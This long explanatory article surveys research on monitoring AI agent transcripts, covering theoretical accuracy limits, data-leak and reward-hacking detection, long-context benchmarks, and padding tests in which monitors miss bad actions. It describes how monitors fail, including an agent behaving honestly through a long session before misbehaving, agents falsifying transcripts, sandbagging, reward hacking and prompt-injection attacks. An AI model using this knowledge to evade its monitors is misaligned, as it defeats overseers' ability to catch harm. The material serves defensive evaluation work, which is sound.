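Any monitor flags some of the possible transcripts and passes the rest. Its recall is the probability that a bad run produces a transcript it flags, and its false positive rate is the probability that a harmless run does. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between those two probabilities that any monitor could achieve, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ½ × TV. If bad and harmless runs produce the same transcripts equally often, TV is 0 and every monitor scores 50%, however capable it is. If TV is 0.6, the best possible score is 80%.

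In the experiments, an assistant serves several customers at once and might give one customer another's data. When a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, the assistant states one, and the monitor has to decide whether it leaked from somebody else's records. For each of 40 kinds of detail, the test draws two values at random from a pool of four equally plausible ones and tosses a coin to decide which belongs to the user. A leaked value therefore looks exactly like a correct one, and TV is 0.

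Each condition used six to nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models. Some monitors also received the result of a second run of the same request, made after the other customer's data had changed. Others received the user's true value from the database. Half the conditions added an explicit rule for making the comparison, such as blocking the answer if it differed between the two runs.

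| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it. Its imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, usually because it repeated the value it had already seen. The proof covers any monitor, so the age of the models makes no difference to the top row. In the other two rows, a current model might well do better without the rule. Few of the models recognised that they could not verify the case. When they were allowed to give that answer, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless answers.

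Another experiment added evidence to the transcript. In its clearest version, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction had no effect where TV was 0. A score near 50% can therefore mean either that the transcript holds no evidence or that the monitor isn't using it, and better instructions help only in the second case.

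This distinction also changes how to read the test on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. With a single transcript, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because the monitors were doing no better than guessing even on the shortest sessions. When they had both the second run and the rule, which was everything they needed, accuracy on longer sessions fell by as much as 39 points for two of the seven monitors and held steady or improved by up to 9 points for the other five. So if a monitor performs equally well on short and long transcripts, a tester should check that it was doing better than guessing on the short ones.

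Language models are poor at judging whether a transcript contains the evidence. Two leading models wrongly certified all 40 handwritten cases in an early version of the benchmark as impossible to decide from one transcript. In 25 of the 28 pairs where the values could be meaningfully compared, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by distrusting large values. Correcting this flaw overturned three of the paper's findings.

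The sessions were artificial, and most misbehaviour leaves some trace in the transcript. But the argument applies wherever the misconduct is a difference between what the agent did and what it would otherwise have done. For example, an agent that deliberately does a task badly may leave the same transcript as one that tried and failed. *The Oversight Gap* mentions this case but does not test it.

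### What outside records add

Many acts that don't show up in the transcript leave traces on the computer. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some of them under attack. They kept each transcript with the list of available tools, and separately logged system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or send data. They trained or prompted ten detectors, some of them language models, on each kind of evidence. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so guessing would score 0.5.

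| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies passwords into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Text that the agent looks up contains planted instructions | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Planted text steers the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The password theft never appears in the transcript, because the tool does it without reporting it to the agent. Planted instructions do appear there, since they change what the agent reads and writes, but they cause no unusual activity on the machine. System calls therefore supplement the transcript but are a poor replacement for it.

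Zheng and colleagues tested whether a transcript is enough to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in a test instead of doing the task. They gave Claude Opus 5 the task description, transcript and score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. It judged each transcript three times and was right 36.4% of the time on average. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and accused 62.5% of the honest ones. The sample was small, with 26 tasks and apparently 40 cheating and 40 honest transcripts, which would fit the error rates.

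The results don't quite support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the transcript alone does not carry enough signal. A monitor with no evidence would be right about half the time, and this one did worse. Reversing its majority verdicts would have made about 64% of them correct, which suggests that the transcripts held some evidence and that the model misread it. Because the sample is so small, part of the shortfall may also be luck. The result is a good reason not to trust this model with this prompt, but it is weaker evidence of what a better monitor could do with the same text.

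The full system also uses records from the software that runs the test, such as which files reached the grading program and where the score came from. It gave a verdict on 87.5% of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct, which is 84% of all runs. It labelled none of the 60 cheating runs clean, although it gave no verdict on eight and classed two as honest runs of a task that could be exploited. The improvement from 36% to 96% overstates what the records contribute, because the two figures come from different sets of runs and the full system also analyses each task for weaknesses beforehand.

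Each of these records answers a question that the transcript may leave open:

| Outside record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| System-call log | Which files a tool really opened, and where it sent data |
| Version of the code now running | Whether a fix that the agent reported is in use |
| Source code of the grading program | Whether an attempt to cheat could have changed the score |
| Log of how the score was produced | Whether the attempt did change it |
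| A second run under altered conditions | Whether the result depended on something it should not have |

A second run is the most awkward of these to use, because a language model rarely words its answer the same way twice. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors that compared only the detail the user had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers. Whoever sets up the comparison therefore has to decide in advance where a leak might appear.

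Outside records also matter because agents can tamper with transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Agents may also be able to tamper with logs on their own machines. King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the agent's sandbox and acknowledge that a malicious agent could try to interfere with it. For the migration, the best evidence would be the access log that the storage provider keeps for account 9026. It would show batch-04 arriving whether the agent or the script had moved it, and neither could alter the entry unless the company had given the agent control over the log.

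## Reading long-context benchmark scores when choosing a model

An organisation that knows what evidence to expect can compare models using published scores on long-context benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about long inputs. Nearly all of these questions tell the model what to find, count or follow, so the scores measure only part of what a monitor would need to catch the hotel company's agent. They are most useful for ruling models out, because a model that often fails to find a fact named in the question is unlikely to notice one it wasn't told to look for.

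### Finding a passage

Greg Kamradt's 2023 experiment with the sandwich in the park became the standard test of retrieval, known as needle in a haystack, where the needle is the hidden sentence. For example, the sentence "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot" might be hidden in a volume of business essays, and the model asked where the spare key is. The words "spare key" appear in the question and the needle but nowhere else in the volume, so the model can match them with hardly any understanding of either sentence. Leading models were already close to perfect on this test when Hong and colleagues published *Context Rot* in July 2025, so a high score no longer helps in choosing between them, though a low score is still a good reason to reject a model.

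*Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and others, found that early long-context models answered questions best when the relevant passage came near the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it came in the middle. A monitor with this weakness would overlook the part of a run where the agent does most of its work. By 2025 the problem had largely disappeared from simple look-ups. Hong and colleagues placed needles at 11 depths and found no notable difference in performance. Position still mattered in another of their tests, where models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one odd word among the repetitions. The models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came early, especially in long inputs.

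Later benchmarks made retrieval harder. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) describes RULER, a 2024 benchmark with 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. A small tracing item might place the statements "A = 12", "B = A" and "C = B" far apart and require the model to list every variable that equals 12. An aggregation item might require it to find the most frequent noun in a long random list. RULER therefore includes some simple integration, but its overall score mixes this with plain look-ups.

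In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the model reads a long invented conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. The model then has to reproduce the second poem. Because all the poems share a topic, it must keep track of their order. Monitors often need this ability, because agent transcripts are full of near-identical passages. An agent may run the same tests thirty times, and whether its final report is honest depends on the last run. MRCR scores need careful interpretation, though, because the model must also begin its answer with a given string of random characters, and it gets zero if it leaves them out, however well it copied the poem.

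Hong and colleagues' experiments help explain why a good needle score predicts so little. For each question they wrote eight needles, some worded much like the question and others more loosely related to it. The better models found even the loosely related needles in short inputs, but as the input grew, their accuracy on those fell faster than on the closely worded ones. A question and its answer can have little wording in common. In one item from NoLiMa, a benchmark they discuss, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. A monitor usually has to answer whether the agent did anything wrong, and that question resembles the evidence even less, since it shares no words with, for example, an entry that moves batch-04 to account 9026.

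Adding one passage that resembled the answer but was wrong lowered accuracy further, adding four lowered it more, and the effect grew with the length of the text. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate, and the text also contained advice from a college professor and advice the writer had since given up. The GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 more often replied that the text contained no answer. The second mistake is the more cautious one in a chat assistant, but a monitor that makes it would miss the agent's misbehavior.

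The type of filler also affects scores. All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Transcripts are coherent, so a test with jumbled filler probably overstates how well a model would monitor them. Hong and colleagues also describe Latent List, a test in which a model follows a series of changes to a list. Filling the input with changes that cancel each other out hurt performance more than filling it with harmless print commands. This is relevant to monitoring coding agents, which constantly make edits and then undo them.

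Their most realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. In one version the model read the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and in the other it read only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, which requires only finding two passages and subtracting one date from the other. Claude Sonnet 4, answering without a reasoning step, replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

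### Counting items and following links

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which nearly every line of the input can matter. In a small example, each line contains a date, a user number and a short review of a phone app. The model has to say how many reviews are positive, which user wrote the most negative ones, or whether negative reviews were more common before or after 1 June. No single line contains the answer. A 128,000-token input holds roughly 2,500 reviews.

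Each line is easy to judge alone. The texts come from existing collections that people have sorted into categories, and Bertsch and colleagues removed the few that two weaker models both misjudged. They asked 400 questions at each length. They have since added results for newer models, but none of the models below is current.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
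| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for wrong counts, so they are not percentages of correct answers. A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75, so a count that is off by five scores 0.24. An error of that size can matter to a monitor. In the earlier example, an agent with a $500 limit rents 60 computers at $9 each, for a total of $540. A monitor that counted 55 would calculate a bill of $495 and miss the overspending.

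To find out what made the task hard, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct category of every line, so they only had to pick out the relevant lines and add them up. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and no more on long inputs than on short ones. The models could evidently classify the lines, but they made mistakes when combining thousands of classifications, much as people in the reading experiments knew two facts but failed to put them together.

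Some of the lost points come from questions the models never answered. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance before it finished reasoning on 64% of questions, and each of those scored zero. GPT-5.2 often declared the task impossible. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, so GPT-5.2 scored 17% overall and GPT-5 scored 37%. GPT-5.2 trails GPT-5 by more than 20 points at every length here, which someone choosing a model by MRCR would not expect, because GPT-5.2 does very well on that benchmark. For oversight, GPT-5.2's behaviour has an advantage, since a refusal at least shows that the transcript still needs checking.

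The second half of the benchmark is closer to what a monitor reads. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for hours, with questions about details such as how many dice the players rolled or which spells they cast. The answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. The players digress, return to events long afterwards and sometimes revise what happened, so a line can change the meaning of a much earlier one. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens, and 36.5 on three episodes together. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 64.7 to 54.1. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and up to five steps instead of the full text, it scored 16 to 18 points lower, presumably because searching works poorly when dozens of scattered details matter.

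GraphWalks gives a model a list of one-way connections between nodes and tests whether it can follow them outwards from a given node. Each node is named by a string of digits and letters. A short list might be a1→c7, d9→b2, c7→e4, a1→d9, and the question might be which nodes are exactly two steps from a1. The answer is e4 and b2. No single connection joins a1 to either of them, so the model has to combine connections.

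Catching the hotel agent also requires following a chain of links. GraphWalks is a fair test of the link through the account number, which both passages contain. It barely tests whether a model will realise that guests are customers, because the two ends of a GraphWalks link always match character for character. The model is also given the starting point. Hong and colleagues point out that longer GraphWalks inputs also contain larger graphs, so a falling score may reflect a harder problem as much as a longer text.

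### Scores at one million tokens

Two unofficial summaries of Anthropic's test results, *Claude Mythos Preview* and *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, give GraphWalks scores for five models released in 2026.

| Model | Input length in tokens | GraphWalks score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 256,000 to 1 million | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 256,000 to 1 million | 38.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 256,000 to 1 million | 80.0% |
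| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 million | 68.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 million | 79.4% |

The last two scores may not be comparable with the first three, because the lengths differ. Even so, scores improved greatly within a few months. Anthropic reported in March that Opus 4.6 retrieved information accurately across the full million tokens. The model could therefore find a named detail anywhere in its window, but it usually failed to follow a chain of links through it. By June, the best models had closed much of the gap between these two abilities.

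A score of 80% at a million tokens still leaves much room for error, and it is hard to interpret without the same model's score on small graphs. If Fable 5 scored 99% on small graphs, length or graph size would account for nearly all its errors at a million tokens. If it scored 85%, most of those errors would have little to do with length.

Anthropic's more recent publications are less helpful. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 listed GraphWalks as the long-context test. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 replaced it with ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives scores of 87.6% for that model, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for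 Opus 5.

Anthropic regards ProgramBench as a strong measure of long-context coding because some of Fable 5.1's attempts fill the whole million-token window. That view is reasonable for someone choosing a coding agent, but the score is weak evidence for choosing a monitor, because the agent being tested works through a history it produced itself and can run its program to find mistakes. The score also averages over attempts of very different lengths.

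Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a table comparing that model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The table has rows for coding, research, computer use and several kinds of office work, but none for GraphWalks, MRCR, Oolong or any other test of how well models read as inputs get longer. A buyer can reasonably assume that these models read long inputs at least as well as Fable 5 did in June, but can't tell from the table how much better they are or which of the three is best.

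Fable 5.2's cybersecurity filter could also complicate its use as a monitor. In most of Anthropic's applications, requests that trigger the filter go to Opus 4.8 instead, but developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. A transcript in which an agent breaks out of its sandbox might well trigger the filter. The most serious cases could then go to a model that scored 11 points lower than Fable 5 on GraphWalks at a million tokens, or get no verdict.

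### Whether length does harm by itself

Long inputs normally contain more distractions, and the evidence in them is harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove both difficulties and test whether models still performed worse. They took problems that models solve well in short form and split each one into evidence and a question. They put the evidence in one piece at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays before the question.

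The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, solving school arithmetic problems, answering multiple-choice questions and writing short programs. The arithmetic problems included worked steps, and only the final question came after the essays. The main experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To check retrieval, Du and colleagues ran every problem a second time and told the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. One wrong character counted as a failure. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama recited 97% of the problems perfectly both with and without 30,000 tokens of added essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% without the essays to 39.0% with them. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. On the programming problems, Mistral recited 91% perfectly with the same length of essays added but solved none. Without the essays,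 it solved 34.8%.

Du and colleagues summarise the drops in accuracy as 13.9% to 85%. These are percentage points, and the range leaves out some milder results, such as Llama's 12.3-point drop in arithmetic at the greatest length. Retrieval was not always perfect. When Llama added numbers from the list, its accuracy fell 85 points, from 96% to 11%, while perfect recitations fell from 100% to 83%. But imperfect retrieval can't explain most of that drop, because Llama could recite but not solve at least 72% of the problems.

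The next experiments removed the distraction. In one, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another, they masked the extra tokens so that the model could attend only to the evidence and question, which remained 30,000 positions apart. In a third, they put the blanks before the evidence, so that the evidence stood right next to the question, as in a short input. The table gives the change in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 extra tokens.

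| Task | Accuracy in short form | Essays between | Blanks between | Masked tokens between | Blanks before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding listed numbers | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Arithmetic problems | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Short programs | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and short-form accuracy varied by up to about two points between experiments. Mistral's accuracy also dropped, by 7.9 to 34 points when the tokens were masked and by 7.9 to 17 points when the blanks came first.

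The drop in accuracy under masking is the most surprising, because masked tokens take no share of the model's attention and so cannot dilute it. Du and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Models see many more examples of related passages close together than tens of thousands of tokens apart, and may handle unfamiliar distances badly. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the blanks came first and the evidence was next to the question, where the blanks could still draw attention away. No experiment removed both the distance and the blanks, so "length alone" may be two separate problems. The practical result is the same for a monitor, since a real transcript has both.

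The blanks affected the larger commercial models of the time much less. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude 3-series model with blanks between the evidence and the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the effect of 30,000 blanks ranged from a 7-point drop to a 6-point gain. (Claude's figures for two tasks are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copying error.) The exception was Claude's accuracy on multiple choice, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing would score much higher, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer. Du and colleagues did not check recitation for these models, which sometimes refused to recite from long inputs, so the claim of perfect retrieval rests on the two small models.

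### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy. The model first copies out the relevant evidence from the long input. It then receives only that evidence and the question in a new request, so it solves a short problem. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it achieved on the short version without the remedy.

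GPT-4o gained less from reciting first. On the harder of two RULER question-answering tasks, where the model may need to combine documents, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, reciting made no difference at 128,000 tokens. The method also depends on accurate copying. When the open models tried it on RULER, they often copied the wrong material and did worse than when they answered directly.

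That problem would be more serious for a monitor. In the arithmetic test the evidence had its own heading, and in RULER the question indicated which documents to copy. A monitor reading about the hotel migration would first have to recognise that the four passages belonged together, which is most of the task. It could also leave out something that changes the verdict, such as a later message in which the user lifted the rule. Reciting helps a monitor draw a conclusion from facts it has already found, but the monitor can fail well before then.

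### Newer reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often restating the relevant facts. Du and colleagues' remedy also has the model restate those facts, but it then removes the long input, which stays in the context when a reasoning model answers. Restating the facts should still make length harm reasoning models less, and some evidence suggests it does. Hong and colleagues found that turning on reasoning improved answers about the 113,000-token chat histories, but it also improved answers about the 300-token versions, and a gap between the two remained.

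More reasoning stops helping once the input is long enough. Bertsch and colleagues compared the low and high reasoning settings of GPT-5-nano, a small model, on the counting questions. The high setting did better on short inputs, made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens and did slightly worse at 256,000. They suggest that the model works through the lines one by one on short inputs but lacks the room to do so on long ones. For inputs of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong more often when it reasoned for longer. This is probably in part because harder questions lead to both more reasoning and more errors.

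Drops of 50 points from 30,000 masked tokens are therefore a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would perform. Developers have since trained models to work with a million tokens, so their training probably covered distances that Llama's did not, and Fable 5's GraphWalks score suggests that length no longer does that much damage. A smaller effect could easily persist, and agent transcripts can be more than thirty times as long as the 30,000 tokens that Du and colleagues inserted. An organisation can test its own candidate cheaply by adding several hundred thousand blanks to short transcripts that the model judges correctly and checking whether the verdicts change.

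### What to check in a score table

The type of task matters most. A single long-context score may be an average of look-ups and harder tasks, which the look-ups will raise. MRCR and needle tests with loosely worded questions are the most relevant for concentrated misbehaviour, where a single line reveals it. Oolong is the closest match for totals over many steps, and GraphWalks for chains of events. None of these tests covers misbehaviour by omission, such as never opening certain files. Hong and colleagues mention AbsenceBench, which tests whether a model can tell that a piece of text is missing, and report that performance on it also declines as the input gets longer.

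The length at which a score was measured also matters, because it can be far below the size of the model's context window. The ten models on Mai and Attia's leaderboard accept between 300,000 and 10 million tokens, but none of the test inputs exceeds 128,000. Averages over several lengths can also rank models in the wrong order for long inputs. On Oolong's counting questions, o3 averaged 62.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 58.2 across five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. But at 128,000 tokens, Sonnet 4 beat o3 by more than 10 points and ranked second to Gemini 3 Pro, although seven models had beaten it at 8,000. Even a test at 128,000 tokens is too short to settle which model to choose for transcripts of 600,000 tokens.

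Developers usually report scores at the highest reasoning setting. Fable 5's GraphWalks result, for example, is an average of five attempts at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so reading a million-token transcript once costs $8 before any output. An organisation with thousands of transcripts to check may well choose a cheaper setting or a smaller model, and the published score no longer applies. How the benchmark scores missing answers also matters. A model that runs out of space before answering may score the same as one that answers wrongly, but a monitoring system can detect a missing answer and send the transcript to someone else.

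Finally, every one of these benchmarks gives the model a good idea of what to look for.

| Task | What the model knows before it looks for the answer |
|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | The fact to find |
| MRCR | The subject of the passage and its place in the order |
| Oolong | The property to count or compare |
| GraphWalks | The starting node and the rule for following links |
| Monitoring a transcript | The kinds of misbehaviour that would matter |

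The difference is largest for distributed misbehaviour. In GraphWalks the model is given a1 as its starting point and told that every line is a link. In the hotel transcript nothing marks account 9026 as the place to start, and most of the 600,000 tokens are not links. A monitor's prompt can narrow the search, for instance by telling it to list every restriction the user imposed and check each later action against the list. This makes the task more like GraphWalks, but only for misbehaviour that someone thought of beforehand. A high benchmark score is therefore at best a rough upper limit on how often the model would detect such a chain unprompted. Measuring how far below that limit it falls requires tests on agent transcripts.

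## Testing a monitor on transcripts of realistic length

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) reports that benchmarks for monitors rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, although many real coding sessions are several times longer. High recall on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of high recall on long transcripts. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its monitor for Claude Code sessions had caught between 91% and 100% of the bad transcripts in each of four test sets, the largest of which held 187. Each percentage covers a whole test set, so it doesn't show whether recall falls as transcripts get longer. An organisation can test this by adding harmless agent activity (padding) around short transcripts that it has already labelled.

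### Building the test

Suppose the hotel company has 100 short transcripts of about 30,000 tokens each. Every transcript contains one known bad action, such as an agent switching off the backups. The company also has real, harmless agent sessions, which it adds to the short transcripts to make longer versions. It then runs the same monitor, with the same prompt, on every version.

| Version | Tokens added before | Tokens added after |
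|---|---|---|
| Short transcript alone | 0 | 0 |
| Bad action near the end | 770,000 | 0 |
| Bad action in the middle | 385,000 | 385,000 |
| Bad action near the start | 0 | 770,000 |

The short transcript is identical in all four versions, so a consistent change in the verdict must come from the padding. Repeating the test at 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens gives enough points to plot recall against length for each position.

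The company also needs clean transcripts of each length. Without them, a monitor that flagged more transcripts of every kind as length increased would seem to maintain its recall, and the company would miss the rise in false positives. Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 2% takes about 150 clean transcripts with no false alarms. At Fable 5.2's price, running the monitor once on 150 clean and 100 bad transcripts of 800,000 tokens each would cost $1,600.

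Yang and colleagues found that agents' work reports often contain false claims, so a monitor might flag a transcript padded with real sessions for a good reason unrelated to the planted action. Someone should therefore run the monitor on the padding alone and read whatever it flags. The company can also have the monitor cite the entry it flagged, and count a detection only if that entry contains the planted action.

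Comparing overall recall before and after padding isn't enough. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) warn in *The Illusion of Robustness* that overall accuracy can hide individual answers that flip when irrelevant context is added. If recall goes from 90 cases out of 100 to 85, the monitor may have lost five cases, or it may have lost 14 and gained nine. The second pattern means many verdicts depend on irrelevant material. Verdicts may also vary between runs on the same transcript, so the company should run the unpadded transcripts several times to see how many flip without padding.

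### Results at 800,000 tokens

As part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Martin and Roger built two tests using clean Claude Code sessions. In the planted-command test, they added an openly harmful instruction to a command the agent had run in a clean session. The other test used MonitorBench transcripts in which an agent deliberately weakens a computer's security in a less obvious way. They added clean sessions before these transcripts and, in some versions, after them as well.

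The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses to review its own agents. It listed the kinds of harmful behaviour to look for, presented the transcript, and then gave guidance, including examples of legitimate activity that the monitor should not flag. The first line of the answer had to be "true" or "false". Martin and Roger adjusted the wording slightly for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

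When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the MonitorBench actions, the three models missed those actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These multiples are a poor way to rank the models because they depend heavily on how well each model did on short transcripts. For example, a monitor whose miss rate rose from 2% to 60% would have a 30-fold increase, while one that rose from 30% to 60% would have only a twofold increase, despite being worse on short transcripts and equally unreliable on long ones.

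The planted-command test is in some ways more worrying, because the planted actions were obvious. All three models caught fewer of them in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught every one in the long transcripts. The monitors sometimes returned "false" even though the prompt listed harmful behaviours and the transcript contained a plain example of one.

More reasoning usually raised recall. But Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning allowance when given one, and extra reasoning did not raise GPT-5.4's recall on the MonitorBench transcripts with padding at the start.

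### Where the action lies

Martin and Roger moved the planted command to different points in the transcript, and monitors did worst when it was in the middle. This happened both with and without reasoning, but the effect was stronger without. On the MonitorBench transcripts, recall for a monitor without reasoning fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens came before the case and 100,000 after it. Opus 4.6 with reasoning also lost recall, but far less.

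Anthropic published a similar test of its in-house monitor in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor, which ran on Opus 4.6, read each of 20 difficult MonitorBench transcripts three times.

| Padding | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

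Both tests used Opus 4.6 and MonitorBench, so this is not an independent replication, but it shows that much less padding can seriously worsen the monitor's performance. With only 20 transcripts, the differences between the two columns in the first two rows amount to two or three verdicts out of 60 and mean little, but the fall to 5% is far too large to be chance.

The bottom row has twice as much padding as the one above it, so total length might explain part of the drop. But another of Anthropic's results suggests that most of the drop probably came from having so much text after the action. On a broader internal set of bad transcripts, which was probably easier, increasing the padding before the transcript from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens reduced recall only from 81% to 77% without reasoning. With reasoning, recall stayed at 87%.

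A likely reason is that a monitor without reasoning has to give its verdict as soon as it reaches the end of the input, so it has no further chance to pick out an action it missed while reading. A monitor that reasons first can go back over the run and mention suspicious steps before deciding. Anthropic's reasoning monitor also flagged more of the company's internal traffic, 1% against 0.3%, but a general tendency to flag more probably doesn't explain the result, because it would also have raised recall in the other two rows, where the reasoning monitor did slightly worse.

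### Checking at several points in the run

Because text after a bad action makes the monitor much more likely to miss it, Martin and Roger tried running the monitor repeatedly as the transcript grew. Each check covered the transcript up to a certain action. More frequent checks caught more bad actions, because a check was more likely to come soon after each one.

Anthropic already worked this way. Its monitor checked a random 25% of the actions from the most common coding tools, and each check included the preceding transcript, so the company describes the bottom row of its table as less like its real arrangement. If actions are sampled independently, there is about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that neither a bad action nor any of the nine actions after it is checked. At roughly 2,500 tokens per action, about 94% of bad actions would therefore be included in a check with fewer than 25,000 tokens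 after them.

Repeated checks don't remove the text that comes before the action, however. If an agent misbehaves after 800,000 tokens of honest work, those tokens will precede the action at every check. So for a late action, the realistic comparison is the middle row of Anthropic's table, where recall was 63% to 68%, although several checks give the monitor several chances. Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent that the monitor would normally catch could exploit this by working honestly for most of a long session before misbehaving. Removing the earlier text would shorten the input, but it can also remove the instruction or fact that makes an action wrong.

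More checks also mean more false alarms and higher costs. In a run of 400 actions, Anthropic's sampling rate would produce about 100 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of harmless runs would be flagged at least once. The real figure would be lower, because the monitor reads mostly the same text in successive checks and tends to repeat its mistakes. A tester should still measure false positives per run as well as per check. If the run grew steadily to a million tokens, the monitor would read about 50 million tokens over the 100 checks, which would cost $400 at Fable 5.2's price without a discount for repeated text.

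### Reminders and further training

Martin and Roger noticed that models could identify the planted command if the transcript ended right after it, so they inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions after every tool call. This requires only one reading of the transcript. The reminders helped with the openly harmful commands, but not with the subtler MonitorBench actions with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

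That difference makes sense if a reminder mainly prompts the monitor to recheck the step it has just read. An openly harmful command is recognisable from that step alone. Detecting a subtler action also requires working out that a plausible change was unjustified, and a general reminder to be watchful doesn't help with that.

They also fine-tuned, or further trained, GPT-4.1, an older model, on examples 65,000 tokens long. One training set was made of real transcripts with short synthetic attacks inserted. Training on it greatly improved detection in the planted-command test, which is very similar to the training data, but produced no statistically significant gain on MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front.

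The other training set used program-generated business records instead of agent transcripts. A log of company spending, for example, came with a policy stating which employees needed approval for which kinds of purchase. The model had to learn to apply a rule to a long record. The best version made the model slightly better on planted commands but worse on the padded MonitorBench transcripts, and attempts to make the logs more varied also failed.

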